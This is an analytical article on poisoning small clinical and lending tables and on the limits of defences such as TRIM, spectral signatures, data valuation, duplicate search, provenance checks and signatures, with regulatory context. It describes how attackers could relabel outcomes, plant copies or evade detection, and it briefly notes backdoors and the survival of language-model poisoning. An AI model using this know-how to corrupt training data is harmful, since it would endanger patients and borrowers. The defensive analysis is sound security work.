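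Relabelled records have genuine features, so a filter that ignores the outcome has no basis for flagging them. A neighbour-based label check compares each recorded outcome with those of the most similar patients and flags the record if most of those patients had a different outcome. The check works well when similar records nearly always share a label, as with pictures of handwritten digits.

The check works less well on intensive-care patients, because even those at high risk often survive. Suppose a patient died whose ten nearest neighbours were all at high risk, and three of those neighbours also died. The check would flag the correct label, because it disagrees with seven of the ten neighbours, but would pass the record if an attacker had relabelled the death as a survival. It would therefore flag most of the hospital's correctly recorded deaths and miss nearly all the relabelled ones.

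If an attacker marked five survivors as deaths, the check would flag those records, but they would be hidden among dozens of genuine deaths that it also flagged. More data would not solve this problem. In a table of 50,000 records, the neighbours would resemble the patient more closely, but most high-risk patients would still survive, so the check would still flag genuine deaths.

The hospital could instead compare each outcome with the patient's estimated risk. This is less likely to mistake genuine deaths for false records, but a single record provides very little evidence. If a patient had a 30% risk of death, for example, a recorded survival was the more likely outcome.

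### Looking for a hidden group

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for a group of records that stand out together, even if none of them is suspicious alone. Both were designed for neural networks that contain a backdoor. Because such a network has learned to respond to the trigger, its internal representations of poisoned records tend to differ from those of genuine records with the same label.

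The spectral method finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of all records with one label vary most, then removes the records furthest out in that direction. If the poisoned records all differ from the rest in the same way, they account for much of this variation. Activation clustering instead splits the records with one label into two groups and flags one as suspicious, usually because it is unexpectedly small or compact.

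Logistic regression has no internal descriptions, so a hospital would have to apply both methods to the features themselves. An idealised case shows how many false records the spectral method needs. Suppose *n* records share a label and have *d* unrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and *p* of the records are false and shifted by a distance Δ in the same direction. A standard result on random matrices implies that chance variation hides the shift unless, approximately,

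*p*Δ² > √(*nd*).

The hospital has 455 recorded survivors after the attacker relabels five deaths. With 20 features, the false records have to differ from the others by about 4.4 standard deviations for the method to detect them. That difference could be all in one feature, or it could be about one standard deviation in every feature. With 500 false records among 45,500 survivors, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations would be enough, but with only five it would have to be about 14. The method therefore works better on a larger table if the poisoning rate stays the same, but worse if the number of false records stays the same.

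Activation clustering depends on the share of false records, not on the size of the table. The usual algorithm splits the records into two groups so that they lie as close as possible to the centre of their own group. If 455 patients form a round cloud, cutting it in half brings records closer to their centres than separating five false records from it, unless those five lie at least seven to eight standard deviations away. With a smaller shift, the algorithm would probably divide genuine patients, for example into older and younger ones, and the hospital could investigate one of these groups by mistake.

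Missing values can also create groups. After mean imputation, about a third of the hospital's patients have the same lactate value. If the model also receives a missingness mask, the strongest pattern in the table may well be the split between patients who had blood tests and those who didn't.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning of language models can survive defences that filter the training data and defences that rewrite it.

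### Trimmed regression

The most encouraging result on a table of roughly the hospital's size comes from Jagielski and colleagues, who proposed a defence called TRIM along with their attacks on linear regression. TRIM looks for the set of records that a single model can fit best. If the table has *N* records and *p* of them are false, it tries to solve

min over θ and *I* of L(*I*, θ), with |*I*| = *N* − *p*,

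where *I* is the set of records to keep, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the training loss.

Trying every possible set of *N* − *p* records would take too long, so TRIM starts with a random one and fits a model to it. Then, from all *N* records, it keeps the *N* − *p* whose recorded outcomes are closest to the model's predictions and fits the model again. It repeats this until the loss stops changing, which took at most a few dozen rounds.

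The researchers tested TRIM on their warfarin, loan and house-price tables at poisoning rates from 4% to 20%. With TRIM, the mean squared error of ridge regression and LASSO was at most 1% higher than without poisoning, and sometimes lower. TRIM took an average of 0.02 seconds on the house-price table.

Three older methods did much worse. Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and on the house prices it made ridge regression's error 3.28 times as large as with no defence. RANSAC fits models to random subsets of the records and keeps one that has few outliers, but its error was 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model. RONI ("reject on negative impact") trains models with and without a record and drops the record if including it worsens predictions on a small validation set. It raised the error by 18% compared with no defence. The results for Huber regression and RANSAC are from the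 best of five settings the researchers tried. The researchers attribute the failures to the false records' resemblance to genuine ones, since these methods are designed to catch obvious outliers or single records with a large effect.

The researchers gave TRIM the number of false records, which a hospital would not know. If the hospital guesses too low, some false records stay. If it guesses 25 when there are five, TRIM removes the records of at least 20 genuine patients, those whose outcomes the model predicts worst. In the warfarin table, these could be patients with rare gene variants who need an unusual dose. A model trained without them would predict doses well for everyone else but poorly for them.

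The guarantee that Jagielski and colleagues prove has a similar gap. Let α be the number of false records divided by the number *n* of genuine ones. For regression without a penalty, the best solution to TRIM's problem has a mean squared error of at most 1/(1 − α) times that of the clean model, but only on some set of (1 − α)*n* genuine records. With 500 genuine and five false records, the guarantee covers 495 genuine patients, whose mean squared error is at most about 1% higher. It does not cover the other five, who could be the most unusual patients in the table. TRIM may also stop at a worse solution, to which the guarantee does not apply.

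TRIM suits outcomes such as doses and prices better than rare yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a hospital used it on a linear model that predicts death as 1 and survival as 0. A patient with a predicted risk of 5% who did die has a squared error of 0.95², or 0.90. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% whose death the attacker relabelled as a survival has a squared error of only 0.09. TRIM would therefore remove the genuine death first. If the attacker had relabelled five deaths and TRIM were set to remove five records, it would probably remove five genuine deaths and keep all the false survivals, doubling the number of deaths missing from the data.

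The attacks in these tests were also not designed to defeat TRIM. Koh and colleagues' attacks passed a loss filter, which they describe as similar to TRIM, by making the false records easy to fit. TRIM may be harder to fool than a filter that ranks the records once, because it refits the model many times. But even the loss filter caused difficulties for attackers who misjudged how the defender would train the model, so an attacker without inside knowledge might fail against either defence.

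### Data valuation and the need for clean records

Data valuation scores each training record by how much it helps a model predict a clean reference set, which is a separate set of records known to be genuine. The modeller then discards the records with the lowest scores. Two of these methods, KNN Shapley and LAVA, don't require training the model repeatedly. KNN Shapley credits a record when it is among the nearest neighbours of a reference record and has a similar outcome, and averages this credit over every order in which the records could be added to the training table. LAVA measures the overall distance between the training table and the reference set, and gives low scores to records that increase it.

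Koyuncu and colleagues tested both against their erasure attack. No valuation method they knew of could handle missing values, so they first filled the gaps with column means. They counted a defence as successful if the attacked feature became statistically significant again.

KNN Shapley succeeded on the housing data once the modeller had discarded about 5,000 of the 16,500 records (30%). LAVA failed on the wine data. After the modeller had discarded half of the 5,200 records, the average p-value of alcohol was still close to 0.1. The fitted coefficients also remained six to seven times closer to the attacker's targets than to the true values.

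If a valuation method found and discarded every record with an erased entry, the result would be complete-case analysis, the remedy this attack was designed to defeat. The housing attack had only narrowly succeeded against complete-case analysis, with an average p-value of 0.099, compared with 0.641 for the wine attack. This may partly explain why one defence worked and the other did not, although the two tests also differed in the valuation method and the type of outcome.

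The researchers did not try these defences on their two smaller tables, of credit and diabetes records. The success on the housing data would probably not carry over to a table of 500 records, because with about 11,500 housing records left after filtering, even a very small coefficient is significant. If the hospital discarded 30% of its records, it would have 350 left, and a coefficient that just reached significance in the housing data would be only a third of a standard error from zero. The hospital would also lose the records of about 15 patients who died, if the filter removed deaths and survivors at the same rate.

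A clean reference set is hard for a small hospital to build. If the hospital verified 100 of its 500 records, the set would contain about ten deaths and perhaps one patient with any given rare condition. A false record about a kind of patient missing from the set would get a score near zero, neither good nor bad, and would probably stay in the training data. RONI has the same problem. Jagielski and colleagues gave it a validation set of 50 records. At the hospital, a set that size would include about five deaths, too few to measure the effect of one training record.

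The verification could also make the detection method unnecessary, because a hospital that can confirm 100 outcomes from a death register can probably confirm the other 400 from the same register. Valuation is more useful when each check is slow or costly, such as when a specialist has to re-read a scan.

### Searching for copies of the new patient

Alparslan tested a much simpler check against the exact-copy attack on tabular foundation models. Before each prediction, the check searches the context for rows that match the new row in every feature. It needs no clean reference set, fitted model or threshold, and it works even with only one false record. It found every false copy in the experiment.

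Without an attack, the check raised an alarm for 2% of new rows on average. The rate rounded to zero on 19 of the 30 data sets, but it was 9% for spam emails, 19% for wines and 29% for mammography results, because many genuine rows in those data sets are identical. If one new patient in 1,000 were the target of an attack, the check would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one at the average rate and more than 290 at the mammography rate.

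Raising an alarm only when the matching rows have different labels would have missed most of the attacks. The target usually has no genuine duplicate, so its only matches are the false copies, which all have the same label. The rule would, however, have removed the false alarms on every table except mammography, where every row that triggered an alarm had matches with both labels.

An attacker could evade a check for exact duplicates by changing a copied record's lactate value from 2.1 to 2.2. The hospital could search for close matches instead, but it would have to decide how close is suspicious, and genuine patients who resemble each other would cause more false alarms. Imputation can also create false matches, since the software may fill the same gaps in two patients' records with the same values.

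The same search would work for any trained model, including a random forest, as long as the hospital keeps the training table. It has to run at prediction time, because nobody knows which record a false one might be copying until the new patient arrives.

### How ordinary filters change the poisoning rate

Most filters on clinical tables are applied for reasons other than security, but they change the poisoning rate whenever they remove genuine and false records at different rates. Suppose ten of a table's 1,000 records are false, and the attacker has filled in every field of each. Only 40% of the 990 genuine records are complete. Complete-case analysis then keeps 396 genuine records and all ten false ones, so the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 2.5%.

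In general, if ε is the poisoning rate before the filter, *a* the share of false records that pass it and *b* the share of genuine ones, the new rate is

*a*ε/(*a*ε + *b*(1 − ε)).

A filter that keeps a fraction *a* of the false records and *b* of the genuine ones multiplies the odds that a remaining record is false by *a*/*b*, and each further filter multiplies those odds by its own ratio. Suppose a table holds ten false records and about 990 genuine ones. An eligibility rule keeps 70% of the genuine records, a completeness rule keeps 40% of those, and a plausibility check keeps 98% of what remains, leaving about 272. If all ten false records pass, their share of the table rises from 1% to 3.5%. An insider who knows the rules can easily write records that pass.

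Filtering out incomplete records can increase the share of false records more within a group than in the whole dataset. Suppose 99 of the 990 genuine patients died, and only 30% of those 99 patients' records are complete, because staff had less time for paperwork in emergencies. If the ten false records are all complete and recorded as deaths, they make up 9% of the recorded deaths before the filter and 25% afterwards.

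Losing genuine records strengthens an attack that has to outweigh them, but it makes little difference to a backdoor whose trigger no genuine patient has. Filtering can also hinder an attacker. If the trigger is a pattern of missing values, complete-case analysis removes every record that carries it.

A higher poisoning rate makes detection more efficient. With the detector from the first example, the full table of 1,000 records would produce eight true alarms and about 50 false ones. After complete-case analysis, it would still produce eight true alarms but only about 20 false ones. A hospital that plans to drop incomplete records would save work by doing so before it checks for poisoned records.

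Modellers sometimes also balance the two outcomes by training on all the deaths and an equal number of survivors drawn at random. If an attacker has relabelled five of the hospital's survivors as deaths, the table has 55 recorded deaths and the balanced subset has 110 records. The subset includes all five false deaths, so the poisoning rate rises from 1% to 4.5%. If the attacker has instead relabelled five deaths as survivals, the balanced subset has 90 records and contains, on average, half a false record. Balancing then removes most of the false survivals, but it can't restore the five deaths the attacker removed from the smaller class.

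Selecting records for quality carries a different risk when quality is judged by how well a first model fits them. Koh's loss filter selects records this way, and the decoy attacks produce false records that fit well. Records of genuine patients with unexpected outcomes fit poorly, so this selection could remove them and keep the false ones.

Deduplication keeps only one copy of each repeated record, which limits attacks that rely on repetition. It would reduce Alparslan's five copies of a false record to one. This would help considerably with TabICL, against which a single copy failed nearly half the time, but would barely help with a random forest.

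Deduplication would also remove the genuine duplicates that protect a target. The mammography row with 708 of them would be left with one genuine copy and one false copy. One genuine copy may be enough protection for a foundation model, but only if the software keeps records that have the same features and different labels. If it compares only the features and keeps the first record, which one survives depends on the order of the rows.

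## Incidents, surveys and checks on where records come from

In the experiments, researchers gave the attacker access to the data. Incident reports are the only evidence of how often anyone has used such access outside a laboratory, and there are few of them. No public report seems to confirm that anyone deliberately poisoned a model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand patient or borrower records.

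### Confirmed attacks on systems that keep learning

The real attacks that NIST lists had other targets. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post abuse. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family, and the service then misclassified that family.

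All three systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them, and the attackers relied on the next update to include their data. Outsiders can't do this to a mortality model that the hospital trains once on its own records. The spammers also had a strong motive, because a weaker filter would let through their later emails, whereas few people profit from a wrong prediction about an intensive-care patient.

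NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. That is a good reason to expect few attacks on a hospital's records by outsiders, but the staff who enter those records already have some of that control. If the hospital retrains its model every month on new records, staff also get repeated chances to poison it, much as the spammers did with Gmail.

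### False records written for another purpose

False records are much more common than confirmed poisoning, but the people who write them are usually not trying to corrupt a model. In the United States, private Medicare insurers receive more money for patients with more serious diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated in *Upcoding* that patients in these plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in the traditional public programme. Some of the extra diagnoses may be false, and others may only reflect more thorough coding. Insurers profit by changing the inputs to the predictive model that produces the scores and don't need to change the model itself, so this is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

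Fraud of this kind can still end up in training data. A loan applicant who overstates his income wants to mislead the current model. If he later defaults, the lender may train its next model on a record of a high earner who did not repay, which slightly weakens the link that model learns between income and repayment.

Clinical trial data most closely resemble the small tables of a hospital. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2021) covers 526 trials submitted to one journal. Carlisle judged that 67 of the 153 trials for which he had individual patient records contained false data (44%), compared with six of the other 373 (2%). The 153 were not a random sample, so the 44% figure can't be generalised to all trials. But the gap suggests that a reader who sees only summary tables misses most fabrication. The fabricators presumably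 wanted a publication, not to poison a model, but a modeller who pooled their records would still train on false patient data.

Police records can also be manipulated. An officer may record a serious offence as a minor one only to improve crime figures, but a model trained on those figures would underestimate crime in the area. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful police practices. Manipulated records could therefore have reached these tools, but the overlap does not show which tools were trained on them.

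### Patients of unknown origin

Sometimes nobody can tell whether records are fraudulent, mistaken or invented for practice. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two data sets on stroke and diabetes from Kaggle, a website where users share data. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either data set was authentic. According to a Queensland University of Technology press release (QUT, 2026), the data sets scored 0 out of 9 on the provenance items of a standard reporting checklist.

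Researchers had nevertheless used these data to build models in 125 published studies. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven of the articles.

Basic checks would have raised doubts about the data. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), the tables contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual in real patient data. A filter that favours complete records would have accepted the tables. When Gibson and his supervisor Adrian Barnett criticised one of the studies, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. The journal later retracted the study because its authors could not establish where the data came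 from.

Gibson and colleagues describe both data sets as large. They do not allege an attack, so the case is not evidence of how often people poison models. But it shows that an attacker without access to any hospital could have reached clinical models by uploading a plausible table and waiting for researchers to use it. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on the site are legitimate for testing methods but not as primary evidence for medical decisions.

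### How much the lack of reports proves

No one seems to have published a systematic search of hospitals' training tables for poisoning. If 100 hospitals searched their tables and found none, and every search were certain to catch an attack, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such tables were poisoned. If a search caught only one attack in ten, that limit would rise to nearly 30%.

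The detection rate is probably low. A targeted attack hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, and a wrong prediction about one very ill patient looks like an ordinary error. A hospital that overwrites its training table when it updates the model also destroys the evidence. A hospital that did find an attack might prefer not to publicise it.

Deliberate poisoning of small tables is probably rare. The lack of reports is some evidence of this, and an employee who can falsify training records usually has simpler ways to make money or do harm, such as submitting a false bill or altering a patient's own chart. The available evidence isn't enough to tell how rare it is.

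### What practitioners have reported

Surveys could in principle find attacks that never became public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of these said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. They most often named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. These answers show what organisations feared before the present generation of AI systems, not whether they had been attacked.

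In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 139 practitioners about attacks that had taken place. They found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced a threat. People who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently from others, so some of the variation in the answers probably reflects what respondents had learned to look for.

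The same group later surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions of published attacks (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). Every type of attacker assumed in the research was possible somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available. This is a reason to give the white-box experiments less weight when estimating risk from outsiders. It applies less to insiders, who may have a copy of the table.

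None of the three surveys focused on small tables of patient or borrower records. Even a representative survey would miss unnoticed attacks, as the incident reports do, because respondents can report only the attacks they noticed.

### Eight hypothetical attacks on health care

With so few incidents to study, Abtahi and colleagues worked out how attacks on health care could happen. Their article opens with a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients for years because an insider has poisoned it. The eight scenarios that follow are also hypothetical. The table gives their estimates of how long each attack would go undetected and how confident they are in each scenario.

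| Target | Attacker | Time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detection in radiology | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model for clinical decisions | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduling | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pathology model shared by several sites | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
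| Automated note-taking at patient visits | Group that stages fake visits | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ transplant allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past triage records | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial foundation model | State hackers, a vendor's employee or a competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

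None of the scenarios is rated high, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to health care. A medium rating means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and a low rating means that the researchers extrapolated with considerable uncertainty. They say the staged visits have no precedent and estimate their cost at $50,000 to $200,000.

Five of the attackers are insiders who use access they already have. The scenarios are reasonable evidence that insiders have opportunities to poison data, but they give no information about how many would do it. The article's figure of 100 to 500 poisoned samples comes from other kinds of model and does not make the scenarios more likely for a small table.

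The transplant scenario is the closest to the hospital's situation. Abtahi and colleagues expect slow detection there because the populations are small and the outcomes take years to appear. Deaths in intensive care appear much sooner, but small numbers would still delay detection. Suppose an attacker has relabelled as survivals five of the eight deaths among the table's 80 patients under 40. The model then predicts about three deaths among the next 80 such patients, but eight die. If three were expected, chance alone would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time, so a doctor who examined this group would be suspicious. But an analyst who routinely checked 20 groups of this size would find at least one discrepancy this large about a fifth of the time even without an attack. If the hospital admits 80 patients under 40 a year, detection could plausibly take a year or more.

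Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy laws in the United States and the European Union slow detection by restricting comparisons of records across patients and institutions. This is a serious obstacle for a model shared by many hospitals, but it should matter less to one hospital comparing its own table with its own laboratory and death records.

### Testing the source instead of the record

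The record of a relabelled death can look ordinary, but the hospital may know who entered it. Provenance lets the hospital check whether a record's source is reliable instead of whether the record looks odd. After an attack, if the hospital traces one false record to a clerk, it can also recheck everything that clerk entered.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) built a detection method on this idea in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They group the training records by source, such as the device or person that supplied them. For each source, they train one model with its records and one without, then test both on records they trust. If the model does better without the source, they discard all of its records. The method resembles the older RONI, which tests one record at a time, but the combined effect of several false records from one source is easier to measure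 than the effect of a single record.

Another version of the method handles cases in which no record can be trusted. It sets aside part of the data from every source for evaluation. When it tests a source, it also leaves that source's records out of the evaluation data, so a dishonest source cannot influence its own test. In the paper's experiments, grouping records by source caught more poisoned data than existing methods did.

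The advantage shrinks when each source supplies only a few records. Suppose 25 clerks each entered 20 of the hospital's 500 records, and each clerk's records include about two deaths. Leaving out one clerk's records removes 4% of the table and may not change any predictions in a trusted set of 100 patients. If the model does get one more patient right, that could easily be luck.

A simpler check on each clerk's death rate has the same weakness. If a clerk relabels half the deaths in 20 records as survivals, one death remains where two were expected, but an honest clerk would report one or none 39% of the time. With 100 records, the same relabelling would leave five deaths instead of ten, and an honest clerk would report five or fewer about 6% of the time. With 500 records, it would leave 25 instead of 50, and an honest clerk would report 25 or fewer less than once in 10,000 times. The check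 therefore works only when a source supplies enough records for its normal pattern to be clear.

Merging small sources, for example by testing wards instead of clerks, gives larger groups but dilutes the false records with those of honest colleagues. Sources also differ for legitimate reasons. A ward that admits the sickest patients will have an unusual death rate, and removing its records could leave the model with no data on such patients. When a small source gives a suspicious result, using that result to choose which records to check by hand makes more sense than discarding the source automatically.

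The method also assumes that the recorded origin is true. In the Kaggle case, Retraction Watch found that several papers using the same stroke data named different sources. Two papers referred to clinics in Bangladesh, while others named the World Health Organization, clinical volunteers or records from the consultancy McKinsey. If anyone can type a hospital's name into the origin column, that column is no more reliable than the rest of the row. An attacker who can fill in the column could also attribute five false records to five different clerks, so that no source looked unusual.

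### Models that read a live table

A hospital that trains a model once can keep the training table and examine it later. A tabular foundation model may instead read the current table at every prediction. Alparslan points out that data platforms already allow this. Anyone who can write to the table can then change the next prediction without waiting for a training run.

A bank employee could insert a false row at 10:04, let the model assess a friend's loan application at 10:05 and delete the row at 10:06. The nightly backup would not contain the row. A log that recorded only the application and the decision would not reveal the tampering either, because both would look normal.

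Alparslan concludes that three familiar security measures have to cover the context rows as well: access control, traceability for each prediction, and validation at the moment of prediction. The search for copies of the new row is one form of validation. Access control limits who can write to the table. In the bank, the people who submit applications should not be able to edit the outcomes of past loans. Hospitals and lenders could also require a second person to approve new or altered rows before they enter the context. That would slow the model's response to new data, but few of them need a record to influence predictions within minutes.

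Traceability means an investigator can reconstruct which rows the model used. The simplest way is to save the whole context with each prediction. With 2,400 rows and 20 numerical features, that takes about 400 kilobytes, so 10,000 predictions would need about four gigabytes. A larger system could instead log every insertion, change and deletion with its time and author, and rebuild the table for any given moment. The people who can edit the table must not be able to edit this log.

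A log makes it possible to connect an attack with the employee who carried it out, although it does not prevent an attack by an employee with legitimate access. Alparslan notes that the risk of being identified may deter people from trying. Deterrence should work better on employees, who have jobs to lose, than on anonymous spammers.

### Why signatures do not protect against gaps

Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can show whether someone has changed a table. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and changing even one entry changes the code. A digital signature also links the data to the holder of a secret key. If the laboratory signs a lactate value of 9, a clerk cannot change it to 2 without invalidating the signature.

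Neither tool shows that the value was true when someone signed it. A clerk who enters "survived" for a patient who died can sign the false entry with a valid key. The signature would help investigators identify the clerk later, but it would not stop the model from learning the false outcome.

Signatures on single values do not prevent omission either. If the laboratory in the earlier example had signed each result separately, the attacker could still have deleted the 26 lactate values together with their signatures, and every remaining value would pass a signature check. Koyuncu and colleagues give this weakness as a reason to study attacks with missing values.

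The hospital can close part of this gap by signing whole records, including an explicit "not measured" in every empty field. Deleting a lactate value would then invalidate the record's signature. The hospital could also number the records and sign the total, to reveal whether any whole records had been removed. These measures protect the table from the moment of signing.

Signatures cannot reveal a result that was left out before signing. If a technician hides a result this way, the entry "not measured" will carry a valid signature. To find such omissions, the hospital needs a second list of tests that the technician does not control, such as the analyser's memory or the bills for blood tests. If the laboratory billed for 26 more lactate tests than the table contains, someone should find out what happened to the results. Small tables have an advantage here, because comparing 500 records with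 such a list is feasible.

### What European law will require

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems trained on data to have data governance suited to their purpose. Providers (broadly, the developers of a system) must consider how they collected the data, where the data came from and how they cleaned and labelled them. They must also assess whether they have enough suitable data and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, represent the people concerned well enough and, as far as possible, be complete and free of errors.

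The article sets no minimum number of records and prescribes no method for checking their origin. It does require completeness, but a provider who achieves this by dropping every patient with a missing value may make the table less representative and raise the share of false records. Documenting the gaps and the reasons for them would serve the article's purpose better.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data, which the article calls data poisoning. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside hacker better than a clerk who enters records as part of the job. But the sentence on poisoning is not limited to third parties,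 so a provider would be unwise to ignore insiders.

These rules do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. A lender's model is therefore likely to face the requirements first, while a hospital model that counts as a medical device would probably come under the later date.

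The technical details are also unfinished. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards can presume they comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. A draft on cybersecurity, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, covers data poisoning in nearly the same words as Article 15.

### Voluntary guidance

The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which NIST describes as voluntary guidance, recommends different measures for different attacks. NIST expects ordinary performance monitoring to reveal most indiscriminate attacks, because they lower accuracy noticeably. It calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and suggests countering them with access controls, checks on the data, and records of the data's origin and integrity.

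Security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, led by the US National Security Agency, give more practical advice in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May of that year. This advice is not binding either. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

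The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database, in which users add and sign a new entry for each change instead of overwriting the old one. Before each training run, the organisation verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, it stops the run and audits the data. This is practical for a table of 500 records, and it would expose someone who quietly blanked or relabelled entries already in the database.

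Other parts of the guidance suit small tables less well. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when these are few, but judging by the experiments on training-set size, this may do little against a backdoor. They also mention creating artificial variations of existing records. If a hospital did this without knowing which records were false, it would copy those too. Doubling a table of 500 records, five of them false, gives 1,000 records with ten false ones, so the number of poisoned records doubles while the poisoning rate stays the same.

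The agencies advise that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect changes in the incoming data, while abrupt ones are more likely to indicate an attack. A model poisoned before its first use may show no change, because staff have no clean period to compare it with. A hospital that changes its admission policy could also see an abrupt shift without any attack.

The agencies advise organisations to consider requiring a formal certificate that data from outside contain no known compromised records. Such a certificate covers only the compromises the supplier knows about. Someone who had downloaded the Kaggle stroke table in good faith could have signed one, since nobody had reported a compromise. A buyer would learn more by asking which hospital treated the patients and then contacting that hospital.
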